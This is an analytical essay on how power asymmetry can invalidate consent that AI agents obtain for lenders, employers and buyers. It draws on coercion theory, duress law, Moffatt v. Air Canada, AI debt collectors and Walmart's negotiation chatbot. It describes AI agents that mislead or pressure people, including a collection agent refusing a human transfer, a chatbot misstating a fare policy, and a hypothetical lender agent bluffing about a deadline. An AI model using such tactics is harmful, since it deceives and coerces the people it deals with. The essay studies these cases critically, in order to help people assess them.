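# How power asymmetry undermines consent that AI systems obtain from people

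## What makes agreement count, and how power can undermine it

Companies, employers and public bodies now use AI agents, programs that talk to people and act for an organisation, to ask for agreement. An agent may ask a borrower to accept a repayment plan, a worker to sign a new policy or a patient to share medical records. The organisation behind the agent (the institution) can usually do far more to the person than the person can do in return. It can close an account, cut a worker's shifts or delay a benefit. The institution's leverage is whatever it can do to, or withhold from, someone who refuses, and it can lead people to agree to things they would otherwise have refused. Philosophers, doctors and courts developed tests for judging such agreements between people, and most of these tests apply unchanged when an AI agent makes the request.

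### What consent does

*Consent and the Formation of Preferences* (2026), on the American Philosophical Association's blog, describes a guest who admires an ornament on a friend's bookshelf and takes it home after the friend makes a present of it. The guest seems to do nothing wrong, but taking the ornament without the owner's consent would be theft. In a review of Peter Westen's *The Logic of Consent*, the legal philosopher Heidi Hurd writes that consent also turns a trespass into a dinner party and a battery into a football game. Agreement can also create a duty. A borrower who signs a loan contract takes on an obligation to pay and lets the lender collect money it could not otherwise take.

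According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent*, which deals mainly with medicine, agreement counts as valid consent only if it is informed, voluntary, and given by someone with the capacity to decide. Capacity, or competence, is the ability to understand and weigh the choice. A small child or a delirious patient lacks this ability.

How much the person must know is less settled. Courts have used three standards for what a doctor must disclose: what doctors customarily mention, what a reasonable patient would find relevant, and what this particular patient would find relevant given her own aims. Courts in the United States, England and Wales have largely moved away from the first. Philosophers also disagree about whether disclosure is enough. *Understanding, Communication, and Consent* argues that the person must understand what she is authorising. Others think a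 fair opportunity to understand is enough, even if she never takes it. The difference matters a good deal for online terms, which few people read although almost everyone has the opportunity.

Consent must meet a higher standard than refusal to be valid. A patient who turns down surgery because she has misunderstood the medical facts has still refused, and doctors may not force it on her. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, the need for robust consent grows with the risk and impact of the intervention, and also when the practitioner has a conflict of interest and little supervision. An AI agent that a creditor uses to recover debts has a conflict of interest from the start.

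### Persuasion, manipulation, deception and coercion

Voluntariness is the condition that power threatens most directly, and judging it requires looking at how the asker obtained agreement. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) gives working definitions created for experiments on AI models. An insurer that wants a customer to move to a more expensive policy can illustrate each definition.

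Rational persuasion offers relevant facts and sound reasons and leaves the person free to examine them. An insurer that wants a customer to switch policies might point out that her current one excludes flood damage and that her street has flooded twice in ten years. Manipulation bypasses her reasoning, for instance by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting information. The insurer might show her photographs of ruined living rooms until she is too frightened to ask how likely a flood is. Deception, which Akbulut and colleagues treat as a special case of manipulation, deliberately causes a false belief. The insurer might tell her that it is withdrawing her old policy when it has no plan to do so. Coercion changes her options. The insurer might threaten to delay a valid claim she has already filed unless she switches.

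The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) reports that the philosopher Joseph Raz distinguished coercion, which interferes with a person's options, from manipulation, which leaves the options alone but corrupts the way she chooses among them. Someone assessing an AI agent therefore has to examine both the words of its request and the consequences of refusing it. A single message can fail on both counts. If the insurer threatens to delay the claim but has no intention of doing so, it both pressures and deceives the customer.

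Philosophers disagree about what counts as manipulation. Some define it as influence that bypasses reason, others as trickery, and others include pressure too weak to count as coercion. In 1986, Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King illustrated such pressure with a patient who agrees to take a drug, though he is not convinced he should, because his doctor has made clear that refusing would upset her. He could resist, but he would find it awkward. Medical ethicists widely accept that manipulation undermines consent, but they agree far less about which influences qualify, and some of the hard cases are ordinary. Patients seem more likely to choose the same operation when told it has a 90% survival rate than when told it has a 10% fatality rate, and the surgeon has to put the number one way or the other.

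AI makes it harder to define manipulation by intent. Suppose a company's software tries out many versions of a screen and keeps whichever one gets the most people to buy. It may settle on a version that anyone would call manipulative if a human designer had chosen it on purpose. We could drop intent from the definition, or keep it and conclude that the software manipulates nobody. Michael Klenk takes a middle course and defines manipulation by a lack of concern for whether the influence gives people real reasons. Under a related proposal, the test is whether the designers took enough care to prevent manipulative behaviour. This test suits the assessment of consent best, because it keeps responsibility with the people who deployed the system, and because the damage to the customer's reasoning is the same whatever anyone intended.

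### Threats, offers and baselines

Verbal coercion usually takes the form of a threat. In his encyclopedia article *Coercion*, Maximilian Kiener traces most of the modern discussion to a 1969 paper by the philosopher Robert Nozick. A threat is a proposal to make someone worse off if she does not comply, and an offer is a proposal to make her better off if she does. Both definitions need a point of comparison, which Nozick called the baseline. The baseline can be statistical, meaning the course of events one would normally expect, or moral, meaning the course of events morality requires.

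A robber's "your money or your life" is a threat on both measures, because people normally walk home unshot and have a right to. The two measures give different answers in Nozick's best-known example. A slave owner beats his slave every morning, whatever the slave does. One day he proposes to skip the next beating if and only if the slave performs some task. Compared with what normally happens, this is an offer, because the slave can avoid a beating he would otherwise get. But the owner owes him a life without beatings or slavery, and compared with that, the proposal is a threat. Nozick's solution was to use whichever course of events the recipient prefers. The slave prefers not to be beaten, so the proposal is a threat. Daniel Lyons objected that this makes too much depend on the recipient's own preferences.

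Alan Wertheimer's 1987 theory of coercion centres on moral judgments. It holds that coercion requires both a wrongful proposal and a victim who is morally entitled to give in to it. For example, a man may damage a car if someone will otherwise cut off his arm, but he may not kill someone to save his flower bed. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Coercion*, Wertheimer thought the right baseline depended on what was at issue in the particular claim.

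Defenders of such moralised views argue that an employer who says "sleep with me or I will fire you" is coercive, while one who says "do your job or I will fire you" is not, although the threatened loss is the same. Their opponents answer with the example of a police officer who shouts "drop the gun or I will shoot". The officer acts legitimately but still seems to coerce. This example supports the opponents' use of the word "coercion", but it doesn't fully explain when consent is invalid. Kiener notes that they often admit that explaining why a coerced yes is invalid requires a further judgement, either that the proposal was illegitimate or that the alternatives were bad enough. An assessor will therefore have to make that judgement under either theory to decide whether an agreement is valid.

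Two refinements matter for commercial requests. First, as blackmail shows, an institution's right to do something does not always give it the right to use that thing as a bargaining chip. Reporting a crime to the police is legitimate, but a researcher who threatens to report someone's crimes unless he joins a clinical trial puts illegitimate pressure on him, because the report has no proper connection with the trial. Second, a wrongful threat may be too slight to invalidate a contract signed in response. Someone who signs because of a threat to break her window, for example, might be able to escape the threat some other way or claim compensation afterwards.

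### Why unequal power is not enough

When a surgeon tells a patient that she will die without an operation, her consent is valid even though the surgeon has all the skill and most of the knowledge, and she has no acceptable alternative. Wertheimer and Miller (2014), in *There are (STILL) no coercive offers*, explain that this is because the surgeon is not proposing to violate her rights if she declines. Joseph Millum observes that if the surgeon instead holds a gun to the patient's head to make her agree, she does not give valid consent. In that case, the surgeon has narrowed her options, rather than her illness.

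Some philosophers resist this conclusion when poverty, rather than illness, limits a person's options. Suppose a poor man can get a life-saving drug only by joining a risky trial that supplies it free. Some would call his consent involuntary because none of his options is decent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on informed consent compares him with a rich patient whose only choices are death and a drug with miserable side effects. She has no decent options either, but nobody thinks her doctor must withhold the drug. The entry uses the 2010 earthquake in Haiti to counter the objection that the poor man's predicament, unlike hers, comes from injustice. American military doctors performed life-saving amputations after the earthquake on patients who consented, and the operations were permissible whether or not injustice, even American injustice, had contributed to the injuries.

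This argument shows that a lack of good alternatives does not by itself void consent, not that alternatives are irrelevant. If the investigators gave the poor man the drug whether or not he joined their trial, his decision about the trial would seem more voluntary. Joel Feinberg went further and held that an offer can coerce even when the person making it did not cause the other's need. His example was a millionaire who will pay for a child's life-saving treatment only if the mother sleeps with him. Wertheimer and Miller reject that whole line of thought. Someone who agrees with them can still condemn the millionaire for exploiting the mother, though not for coercing her.

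An unwelcome condition does not make an agreement involuntary either. *Distinguishing appropriate from inappropriate conditions on research participation* (Steel and Wendler, 2022) points out that essentially all voluntary agreements come with conditions. Cancer patients must turn up at set times and accept scans, and researchers may properly require the same of volunteers, but not that they wash the researchers' cars at weekends. On Steel and Wendler's account, the difference is whether the condition serves the legitimate purposes of research, which are broader than the scientific question of the particular trial.

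The same caution applies to differences in wealth. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Applications for theories of coercion* concludes, of relations between rich and poor countries, that "something further is required" before a disparity amounts to coercion. Even Scott Anderson, who defines coercion in terms of power, thinks it occurs only when one party uses a significant power differential to constrain or alter what the other can do.

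But a powerful party can use its position without making a threat. When a doctor asks her patient to join a study she runs, he may fear that refusing will harm his care. If the fear is well founded, or the doctor has encouraged it, his consent is invalid under medical ethics. Many would say the same even when she has done nothing to cause the fear, because he depends on her and cannot be sure how she will react. It is therefore not enough for an institution that people depend on to stay silent about the consequences of refusal. It may need to tell them plainly that nothing will happen if they say no.

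### An invented case: Mara and the lender

Mara, an invented borrower, owes a lender $900 and is two weeks late with her payment. The lender's AI agent messages her with a plan that spreads the debt over six months for a $180 fee. The plan would require her to take any dispute to a private arbitrator instead of a court, and it would let the lender read her bank transactions. The lender wants an answer today, and when the agent tells her that her account will otherwise go to debt collectors tonight, she types yes.

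Whether this message is an offer or a threat depends on the baseline and on facts that Mara cannot see. If the lender sends every account to collections at two weeks, as its contract and the law allow, the plan gives her a way to avoid something that was coming anyway, and it looks like an offer on both baselines. If the lender normally waits a month but moved her date forward to hurry her, tonight's deadline leaves her worse off than in the normal course of events, and the proposal is a threat on the statistical baseline. If the lender routinely sends accounts to collections earlier than its contracts permit, the case resembles Nozick's slave owner, because collections tonight would be normal for this lender but would still leave Mara with less than she has a right to. If nobody has scheduled the account for collections, the agent has deceived her.

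Even if a lender has every right to send the borrower's debt to collections, it might be wrong to demand access to her bank records in exchange for holding off. Reading her transactions could help the lender set instalments she can afford, which would make the condition similar to requiring scans in a cancer trial. If the lender wants the data for marketing, the condition is closer to requiring trial participants to wash the researcher's car.

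Whether Mara's yes should count depends on the answers to several questions:

1. For whom does the agent act, and does Mara know it? What is her fallback, meaning the best course open to her if she refuses, and how much worse off would refusing leave her than if the message had never come?
2. Is the threat of collections tonight illegitimate pressure of the kind that lets a court undo a contract for duress, and did she have a reasonable alternative to giving in?
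3. Are the fee and the arbitration clause so unfair, and the bargaining so unequal, that a court would refuse to enforce them as unconscionable?
4. Did she freely agree to let the lender read her transactions, when she could not get the plan without doing so?
5. Did the layout, wording or timing of the message steer her to a choice she would not otherwise have made?
6. How much of her yes came from the agent's skill with words, and how much from what the lender could do to her if she refused?
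7. Could she have said no, asked for time or reached a human being, and can she get out of the agreement now?

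## Finding out who the AI acts for and what it costs to refuse

An assessor who wants to know whether an AI agent obtained a genuine yes should establish who the parties are and what is at stake before studying the wording of the request. The work has four steps:

1. Name the institution the agent acts for, including any collector or contractor in between.
2. Find out whether the person knew, when she answered, that she was dealing with an AI and whose it was.
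3. List the institution's sources of leverage over her.
4. Estimate her refusal cost by comparing her position after a refusal with her position if nobody had asked.

The institution usually holds the facts needed for the last two steps, such as when it would really have closed an account. An assessor who hears only the customer's side will often get them wrong.

### Who is asking

In debt collection, it can be hard to identify the institution an AI acts for. In May 2026 Futurism, drawing on reporting by Wired, described a call to a Seattle man named Ben from "Eve", a voice agent used by the collection company ProCollect. Eve asked him to pay $266 over a dispute with a former landlord, which he had already settled. The agent would not transfer him to a human. He reached one only after several minutes of deliberately absurd conversation, and that person confirmed that he had settled the debt.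 Such errors are common because creditors sell old debts to other companies and pass on the records in spreadsheets. The company that calls may be several steps away from anyone who knows whether the debt still exists.

The start-up Altur places more than 2.5 million debt calls a month with AI agents, and its cofounder Pedro Fernández told Wired that debt collectors are among the industry's best early adopters. On Y Combinator's *Altur* page, the founders write that their agents collected over $6 million for banks in the six months after the company's launch in Mexico. In *How AI Can Make Third-Party Collections More Consumer-Centric*, the debt collector TrueAccord describes AI software that checks callers' identities and sets up payments on incoming calls. On outgoing calls, the software confirms that it has reached the right person, gives account details and sometimes negotiates.

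Borrowers have begun to use agents too. Prodigal, which works with collection agencies, reports in *Your agents are talking to bots* that its clients received thousands of calls from AI agents acting for borrowers over a few months. In its example, the caller gives the borrower's name, asks for settlement options and hangs up after seven minutes. The human collector never realises the caller is a machine.

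*AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) compares the long-standing legal rules for people who act on behalf of others with the way AI agents work. When a human agent names the principal (the party she acts for) and has authority to make the deal, the contract binds the principal and the other party. Knowing who the principal is, the other party can judge whether to do business with them. If the agent hides the principal's existence, the other party can hold the agent personally to the contract. That remedy doesn't work against software, which has no money and cannot be sued. Riedl and Desai point out that developers train AI models to be honest but have not made disclosing the principal part of that honesty. They propose adding it, along with a duty of loyalty to the agent's own user.

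Disclosing who an AI agent acts for matters for consent as well as liability. The message Mara received carried the lender's name, so she knew who the agent acted for. If she had met the same agent inside a budgeting app and taken it for a neutral adviser, she would have read "take the plan tonight" as advice from someone on her side, and might never have asked what the lender stood to gain.

### When an institution answers for its chatbot

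In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked a chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that travellers could claim the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even if they had already flown. The reply linked to the airline's policy page, which ruled out claims after travel. Moffatt bought two flights for 1,630.36 Canadian dollars, applied within the 90 days, and did not get the refund.

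In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, the airline argued that it was not liable for what its chatbot told customers. Rivers (2024), who decided the case for British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, understood the airline to be suggesting that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called this "a remarkable submission". Rivers found that the chatbot was part of the airline's website, that the airline was responsible for everything on the site, and that customers did not have to check one part of it against another. Rivers ordered the airline to pay $650.88 in damages plus interest and fees, for a total of $812.02.

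The legal ground was negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt had to show that the airline owed a duty of care, that it negligently made an untrue or misleading statement, that relying on the statement was reasonable, and that doing so caused a loss. Having to prove negligence limits how much the ruling helps other customers. A company that had tested its chatbot thoroughly could argue that it took reasonable care, whereas Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how its chatbot worked. The airline also relied on its contract terms but did not produce them, so the ruling does not settle whether a clear disclaimer would have helped its defence.

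*Moffatt v. Air Canada* is a small-claims decision and does not bind other courts. The law firm McMillan notes in *A Word of Caution* that the decision does not make clear whether the chatbot used AI. Sookman (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada a misrepresentation by an AI chatbot*, treats the ruling as an incremental step from earlier law, which dealt with pre-programmed tools. A modern agent composes its own replies, so perhaps nobody at Mara's lender wrote the sentence about collections tonight. That should make little difference to the outcome, because Rivers relied on the airline's responsibility for its website and did not ask who had drafted the chatbot's answer. Revilla and Saenz (2025), in *How AI Is Reshaping Supplier Negotiations*, similarly advise companies that they are responsible for mistakes made by their AI negotiating tools.

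Promises raise a slightly different problem from false statements. An agent might tell Mara that the lender will waive the fee if she pays early, although the lender never authorised this. If the agent were a person, the rule of apparent authority would often protect her. Riedl and Desai explain that when a company gives someone a title and a business card, outsiders can rely on these even if that person exceeds private instructions. A lender that lets an AI agent offer repayment plans in its name has done much the same thing. But Riedl and Desai also warn that software is not a legal agent in the way a person is, so a court would have to extend the rule by analogy.

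### Listing the sources of leverage

Leverage often goes unmentioned in the conversation. An employer's scheduling assistant that asks a worker to take a Sunday shift doesn't need to mention who sets next month's hours. The assessor therefore has to read the contract as well as the transcript, and find out what the institution's systems can do.

| Source of leverage | What to find out | Mara's lender |
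|---|---|---|
| Market position | Could she get the same thing elsewhere, and on what terms? | A credit union would lend her the money more cheaply |
| Legal powers | Can the institution sue, report, fine or withdraw a benefit? | It can pass the debt to collectors, which may damage her credit record |
| Control of an account or job | What does she already depend on it for? | It holds her loan and can add a late fee |
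| Information | What does it know about the consequences of refusal that she does not? | It knows whether it would really act tonight, and what usually happens to borrowers afterwards |
| Switching costs | How much time, money and trouble would it take to leave? | The credit union needs five days |

Sometimes the same software both makes the request and carries out the consequences of refusing. On Y Combinator's *CollectWise* page, a debt-collection start-up founded in 2024 advertises AI agents that contact debtors, research their assets, handle credit reporting and litigation, and automate enforcement such as garnishments (deductions from wages or bank accounts) and liens (claims on property). This short description is the company's own and doesn't specify how much human lawyers and courts still do. An assessor should check whether refusing a request triggers any of the later steps, and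 how soon. A human caller can set the file aside when a debtor says they have already paid, but an automated system will do so only if someone has built in that step.

The best evidence of leverage is what happened to earlier customers who refused. If a lender's records show that 1,000 borrowers turned down a plan last year and 50 of them went to collections within a week, the assessor can judge the danger of refusing much better from those records than from the agent's wording.

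### What refusing costs Mara

Mara owes the $900 whatever she does, so only the costs each choice adds matter here. If she refuses and the lender acts tonight, she pays a $60 late fee and faces an 80% chance of damage to her credit record, which would cost her $300 in higher borrowing costs. Her expected loss is then $60 + 0.8 × $300 = $300. The plan costs $180, so accepting it saves her $120 on average. It also protects her from the worst outcome, a loss of $360, which matters to someone with no savings.

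But a credit union would lend her enough to clear the debt at a total cost of $120, which is $60 less than the plan, though it needs five days to approve the loan. If she had five days, the credit union would be her fallback and she should turn the plan down. Because she has only until tonight, her fallback is collections and she should accept. The plan is the same in both cases, so the deadline produces her yes. An assessor can check any hurried agreement the same way, by asking whether the person would still have agreed with enough time to use her next best option.

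These sums leave out the arbitration clause and the access to Mara's bank transactions. If avoiding them is worth more than $120 to her, she should refuse even tonight. An assessor who cannot price such terms should list them next to the dollar figure, so that nobody counts them as zero.

The result also depends heavily on the 80% chance of credit damage. Refusing costs $60 plus $300 times that chance, so it is cheaper than the $180 plan if fewer than 40% of borrowers in Mara's position suffer the damage. The lender can look up that rate in its records and Mara cannot, so the lender can profit from her fear of the worst without telling her anything false.

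To find the refusal cost, the assessor still has to ask what would have happened if the lender had never sent the message. The answer differs sharply among three of the possibilities raised earlier.

| What the lender would have done without the message | Mara's loss if nobody had asked | Her loss after refusing | Refusal cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sent her account to collections tonight, as it lawfully does with every account at two weeks | $300 | $300 | $0 |
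| Waited the usual month, giving her time to use the credit union | $120 | $300 | $180 |
| Waited the usual month, and it is only bluffing about tonight | $120 | $120 | $0 |

If the lender treats every account this way, Mara is under real pressure, but the request has not added to it. She is like the surgeon's patient, whose illness has narrowed her options. If the lender brought the date forward to hurry her, the request itself adds $180 to the cost of refusing. The calculation needs correcting if the lender routinely sends accounts to collections earlier than its contracts allow, because it would also score zero. The assessor should then compare Mara's position with what her contract entitles her to, which brings the refusal cost back to $180.

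If the lender is bluffing, Mara would lose nothing by refusing, but she believes she would lose $180. The assessor should record both figures, because she decides based on what she believes. If she accepts, she pays $60 more than the credit union would have charged. A tribunal that followed the reasoning in Moffatt could treat that $60 as her loss from the false statement, if she showed that the lender had been careless and that she would otherwise have gone to the credit union.

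### Pressure without a threat

The calculation so far assumes that people refuse when refusing would leave them better off than agreeing. But they often agree anyway, even when the person asking is a stranger with no power over them. Sommers and Bohns studied this in *The Voluntariness of Voluntary Consent* (2019) because American judges must decide whether suspects freely agreed to police searches. The researchers suspected that people who were not there underestimate the pressure to agree.

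In their first study, an experimenter asked 103 students to unlock their phones and hand them over, explaining only that the phones had to leave the room "to check for some things". Another 100 students, sitting in the same laboratory, read about the request and predicted what would happen. Of the students who were actually asked, 97.1% handed over their phones, 56 of them without hesitation. Only 27.6% of the predictors thought they would do so themselves, and only 14.1% thought a reasonable person would. Those who were asked also felt less free to refuse than the predictors expected, scoring 3.3 on a seven-point scale against a predicted 4.1.

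The gap also appears outside laboratories. Police in Los Angeles asked 16,228 motorists for permission to search during six months of 2006, and all but three agreed. When Sommers and Bohns offered people online a dollar for correctly guessing the percentage who agreed, the average guess was 65%. In later experiments, Sommers and Bohns (2024), in *Consent searches and underestimation of compliance*, asked to read the browser histories on people's phones, and 92% agreed, against 27% who predicted that they would. The gap also appeared when the experimenters asked to search bags, and when they used a more representative sample and paid people for accurate predictions.

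An institution that tells people they may refuse corrects a false belief but may not make refusal much easier. In the second study in 2019, researchers told some students that they could refuse without affecting their participation or payment. The share of participants who knew they could refuse without penalty rose from 30% to 81%, but compliance fell only from 90% to 83%, a difference that was not statistically significant. The students who faced the request also did not report feeling significantly freer. With about fifty students in each group, the study could easily have missed a modest effect.

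Sommers and Bohns offer three explanations for why people agree without any threat. People may defer to someone who seems to be in charge, although these experimenters were undergraduates in ordinary clothes. They may also find it awkward to say no, since refusing implies that the asker is untrustworthy or the request improper. Or they may act on habit, as in an experiment where people let a stranger jump the queue for a photocopier because he "had to make copies", which didn't explain why he should go first.

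The second explanation matters most for AI agents, because awkwardness depends on who is asking and how. In earlier studies by Bohns and colleagues, people agreed less often to requests made by flyer or email than to those made in person. Mara may therefore find it easier to ignore a text message from an AI than to refuse a loan officer across a desk. A voice agent that sounds human and waits for an answer could bring back some of the awkwardness. These experiments can't show whether people respond this way to AI, because every asker was human. The participants were also mostly young women at a university they probably trusted, which may have made them more willing to agree.

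Even so, the results give assessors good reason to distrust their intuition. Someone who reads the transcript calmly a month later and thinks "I would have said no" is in the same position as the predictors, who were badly wrong about themselves. Nor does a very high acceptance rate prove that the agreements were invalid, since people also agree to things because they want them. In a 1996 case before the US Supreme Court, a defence lawyer pointed out that one officer had made 786 consent searches in a year without a single refusal. Justice Antonin Scalia replied that "the fact that it's effective doesn't show that it's unlawful".

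### Walmart and its suppliers

When Walmart used a chatbot to negotiate with small suppliers, most of them agreed to a deal and seemed pleased with the result. Talking Logistics' *Negotiating With A Chatbot* (2023) summarises the three-month pilot, which Walmart ran with the software's maker, Pactum. It covered suppliers of goods and services that Walmart uses itself, such as carts and fleet services. The chatbot reached deals with 64% of the suppliers invited, against a target of 20%, and negotiations took 11 days on average. Walmart saved 1.5% on the spending involved and extended its payment terms to an average of 35 days. After it expanded the programme, the share of suppliers reaching a deal rose to 68%.

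*This A.I. startup is saving Walmart and other big companies millions* (Kahn, 2021) explains how Pactum's software worked at the time. The buyer first set its targets, acceptable trade-offs and limits. The chatbot then asked questions designed to reveal the supplier's preferences, and looked for the deal worth most to the buyer that would still satisfy the supplier. It also repeated people's words back to them so that they felt heard. Under one of its pricing schemes, Pactum took 25% of the buyer's first-year gains. By 2025, according to Revilla and Saenz, Walmart's AI was settling some replenishment terms without human approval.

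About three quarters of suppliers told Walmart that they preferred the chatbot to a human negotiator, according to Gizmodo's *Walmart Uses AI to Negotiate Shopping Cart Prices With Suppliers*. They may well have had good reasons. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Procurement in the Age of Automation* explains that large buyers usually give small suppliers standard terms that they cannot negotiate. The chatbot let them ask for something in return, such as 60 days' written notice instead of a clause letting Walmart end the contract whenever it liked. In follow-up surveys, 83% liked being able to make counteroffers. ASCM's *AI Powers Procurement at Walmart* adds that suppliers felt less pushed into a quick decision because they could consider the offers at their own pace, whereas Mara's lender gave her only until the end of the day.

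These figures come from Walmart and from Pactum, the chatbot's vendor, and both had an interest in showing that the system worked. PYMNTS's *Walmart Reportedly Finds 75% of Vendors Prefer Negotiating With Chatbot* traces the 68% deal rate and a later figure of 3% average savings to a Pactum press release. A supplier that depends on Walmart's orders also has a reason to answer favorably when Walmart asks how it liked the negotiation.

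Even an honest, independent survey would not show whether the suppliers agreed freely, because satisfaction depends on what people compare the deal with. A supplier used to fixed terms may be delighted to get anything in return for a discount, and Mara might give her lender five stars for sparing her a $300 loss, even if the lender had created the danger by bringing the deadline forward. To judge the Walmart agreements, an assessor would need to know what happened to the roughly one in three suppliers that did not reach a deal. If they kept their old contracts and usual orders, refusing did them little harm, and the high acceptance rate probably means that most suppliers found the offers worth taking. If they lost business, some suppliers may have agreed because they could not afford to lose Walmart as a customer.

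## Testing the pressure: duress in contract law

A supplier that gave Walmart a discount because it could not afford to lose Walmart's orders would probably have to honour the deal. Courts undo contracts for duress only when the pressure was illegitimate, and they treat much harsh commercial pressure as legitimate. For centuries, little short of violence or imprisonment counted as duress, and English judges did not recognise economic duress until the 1970s.

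Judges once explained duress as a threat that overbore the victim's will. Kiener and Patterson (2026), in *Economic duress as contextual disqualification*, object that someone who hands over a wallet at gunpoint still makes a deliberate choice. Courts therefore learn more by examining the threat and the alternatives than by asking how frightened the victim felt.

### The American and English tests

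American courts often follow the Restatement (Second) of Contracts, a summary of contract law that the American Law Institute published in 1981. Under section 175, a person can undo a contract if the other party made an improper threat, the threat induced her to agree, and it left her no reasonable alternative. Section 176 lists improper threats, including threats to:

- commit a crime or a tort (a civil wrong such as defamation);
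- bring a criminal prosecution;
- sue, if the person makes the threat in bad faith;
- act in a way that breaches the duty of good faith and fair dealing under an existing contract with the victim.

A lawful threat can also be improper if the resulting bargain is unfair. *Contrived Threats versus Uncontrived Warnings* (Elhauge, 2016) highlights one such rule, for threats that, if carried out, would hurt the victim without significantly benefiting the person who made them.

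The English test is similar. In the UK Supreme Court's *Pakistan International Airline Corporation v Times Travel (UK) Ltd* (2021), Lord Burrows explained that the claimant must prove that she faced illegitimate pressure, that it caused her to agree and, in cases of economic duress, that she had no reasonable alternative. The two systems differ on threats to break a contract. In England these are the main example of economic duress, but according to a comment in the Restatement, such a threat is not improper in itself.

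Two American cases show what courts mean by a reasonable alternative. Loral needed gear parts for Navy radar sets, and its supplier threatened to stop deliveries unless Loral paid more. New York's highest court found duress in 1971, because a delay would have put the Navy contract at risk. In a 1983 loan case, the court found no duress because the borrower could have refinanced with another company.

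Mara's position lies between these cases. A credit union would refinance her debt, but not before tonight. American courts have also counted the chance to sue or consult a lawyer as a reasonable alternative. That is fair for a company with lawyers, but makes little sense for someone with one evening to decide about $900.

### A travel agency and its only airline

Times Travel, a Birmingham travel agency, sold almost only tickets on Pakistan International Airlines (PIAC), then the only airline flying direct between Britain and Pakistan. The two fell out over unpaid commission. Other agents sued PIAC, but Times Travel did not join them, under pressure from the airline.

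On 14 September 2012 PIAC gave its British agents notice that it would end their contracts at the end of October. Three days later it cut Times Travel's fortnightly allocation from 300 tickets to 60, which would soon have put the agency out of business. The existing contract allowed PIAC to do both. PIAC offered a new contract that restored the tickets but required the agency to give up any claim to past commission. When a director of the agency asked to take a draft away and get legal advice, PIAC refused. The agency signed on 24 September.

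In 2014 Times Travel sued to undo the new contract and recover its commission, the largest part of which was more than £1.2 million. The trial judge found that PIAC owed that part, although it had genuinely believed otherwise, and he let the agency undo the contract. The Court of Appeal reversed his decision. By the time the case reached the Supreme Court, both sides accepted that the agency had signed because of the pressure and had no reasonable alternative. They disagreed only about whether the pressure was illegitimate.

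All five judges held that a threat to do something lawful can amount to duress, but they ruled against Times Travel. Lord Hodge, writing for four of them, found only two situations in which English courts had undone agreements because of lawful threats. In the first, somebody threatens to report a crime that the other party or a close relative committed. In the second, somebody who already faces a legal claim uses reprehensible means to manoeuvre the claimant into a weak position, then makes him drop the claim. In one such case, shipowners broke a contract to carry scrap metal to China, then promised their customer a replacement ship and full compensation. The customer stopped looking for another ship. Once it was too late to find one, the owners refused to supply the replacement unless the customer gave up its claims. Lord Hodge thought PIAC had driven a hard bargain but had done nothing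 like this.

Lord Burrows would have treated a demand to drop a claim as illegitimate if the stronger party had deliberately created or increased the other's vulnerability and had made the demand in bad faith, meaning that it did not genuinely believe it had a defence to the claim. PIAC had increased Times Travel's vulnerability by cutting its ticket allocation, but Times Travel had not proved bad faith. With that proof, it would have won under Lord Burrows's test but still lost under Lord Hodge's.

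Lord Burrows and Lord Hodge also disagreed about a 1994 case in which the cigarette distributor Gallaher demanded £17,000 from a wholesaler, CTN, for cigarettes that had been stolen. Gallaher wrongly but honestly believed that CTN owed the money, and threatened to stop giving CTN credit. CTN paid, and the court found no duress. Lord Burrows thought CTN should have won if Gallaher had known the demand was false. Lord Hodge thought even then duress would have required some further misconduct.

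Lord Hodge had several reasons for allowing a near-monopolist to bargain so hard. English law has no general rule against unequal bargaining power and no general duty to negotiate in good faith. A company that is free to refuse a deal can usually set harsh terms for making one, and judges have long left controlling monopolies to Parliament. Businesses also need to know which of their contracts will stand. He doubted that Lord Burrows's test would provide this certainty, because companies often press claims that their lawyers say have only some chance of success.

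Lord Burrows had a good answer on the facts. PIAC did more than benefit from its monopoly, since it withheld money it owed and then cut off most of the agency's tickets. The agency's weak starting position was no reason to protect it less. The decision still allows a rule that would protect Mara more, because Lord Hodge's caution concerned negotiations between businesses and she is a consumer.

### Threats and warnings

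In a 1902 case, fishermen agreed in San Francisco to work a season in Alaska for $50 each plus two cents a salmon. After they arrived, they threatened to stop work unless the company doubled the fixed payment. The company had invested $150,000 in a cannery and could not find replacements in time, so it agreed. The court refused to enforce the increase.

Elhauge explains this result by asking what the fishermen would have done if they had been unable to make a threat. They would have kept fishing, because leaving meant losing the season's wages and paying their own way home, so he calls their threat to leave contrived. If another company had offered them $90, they would have left even if they couldn't make a threat, and telling their employer would have been an uncontrived warning. The employer would have welcomed the warning, because it could then have paid them $100 to stay.

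The argument depends on how each side ranks three outcomes: keeping the existing contract (C), changing it (M) and carrying out the threatened act (T). The person under threat prefers C to M and M to T, since otherwise the threat would be unnecessary or would not work. The person making the threat likes M best. If she prefers C to T, she would keep to the contract if the change were refused, and the threat is contrived. If she prefers T to C, she would carry out the act if the change were refused, and she is giving a warning.

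Suppose Mara's lender could sell her debt to a collector tonight for $600.

| Outcome | Cost to Mara | What the lender receives |
|---|---|---|
| C: the lender waits, and she repays through the credit union | $120 | $900 |
| M: she takes the plan and pays in full | $180 | $1,080 |
| T: the account goes to collections tonight | $300 | $600 |

On these figures the lender would rather wait than sell, so its threat is contrived. But if borrowers who are two weeks late repay only $500 on average, a lender that knows nothing about the credit union would rather sell. It would have sent her to collections even if it had never messaged her, so the message gives her a useful chance to avoid that.

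Elhauge argues that enforcing contracts made under contrived threats eventually hurts both sides. The fishing company would offer lower pay, or invest less in canneries, if it expected workers to use threats to demand more money. And if a change makes the two sides better off overall, the person who wants it can pay for it out of the gain, without a threat.

A threat can be contrived even if the lender will carry it out. A lender might program its system to send everyone who refuses a plan to collections within the hour. That threat is credible, but it is contrived if the lender adopted the rule only to back up its messages. Exaggerating a danger also makes a threat contrived. If only 30% of borrowers in Mara's position suffer credit damage, refusing costs her less than the plan on average, but it will seem to cost more if the agent tells her the damage is certain.

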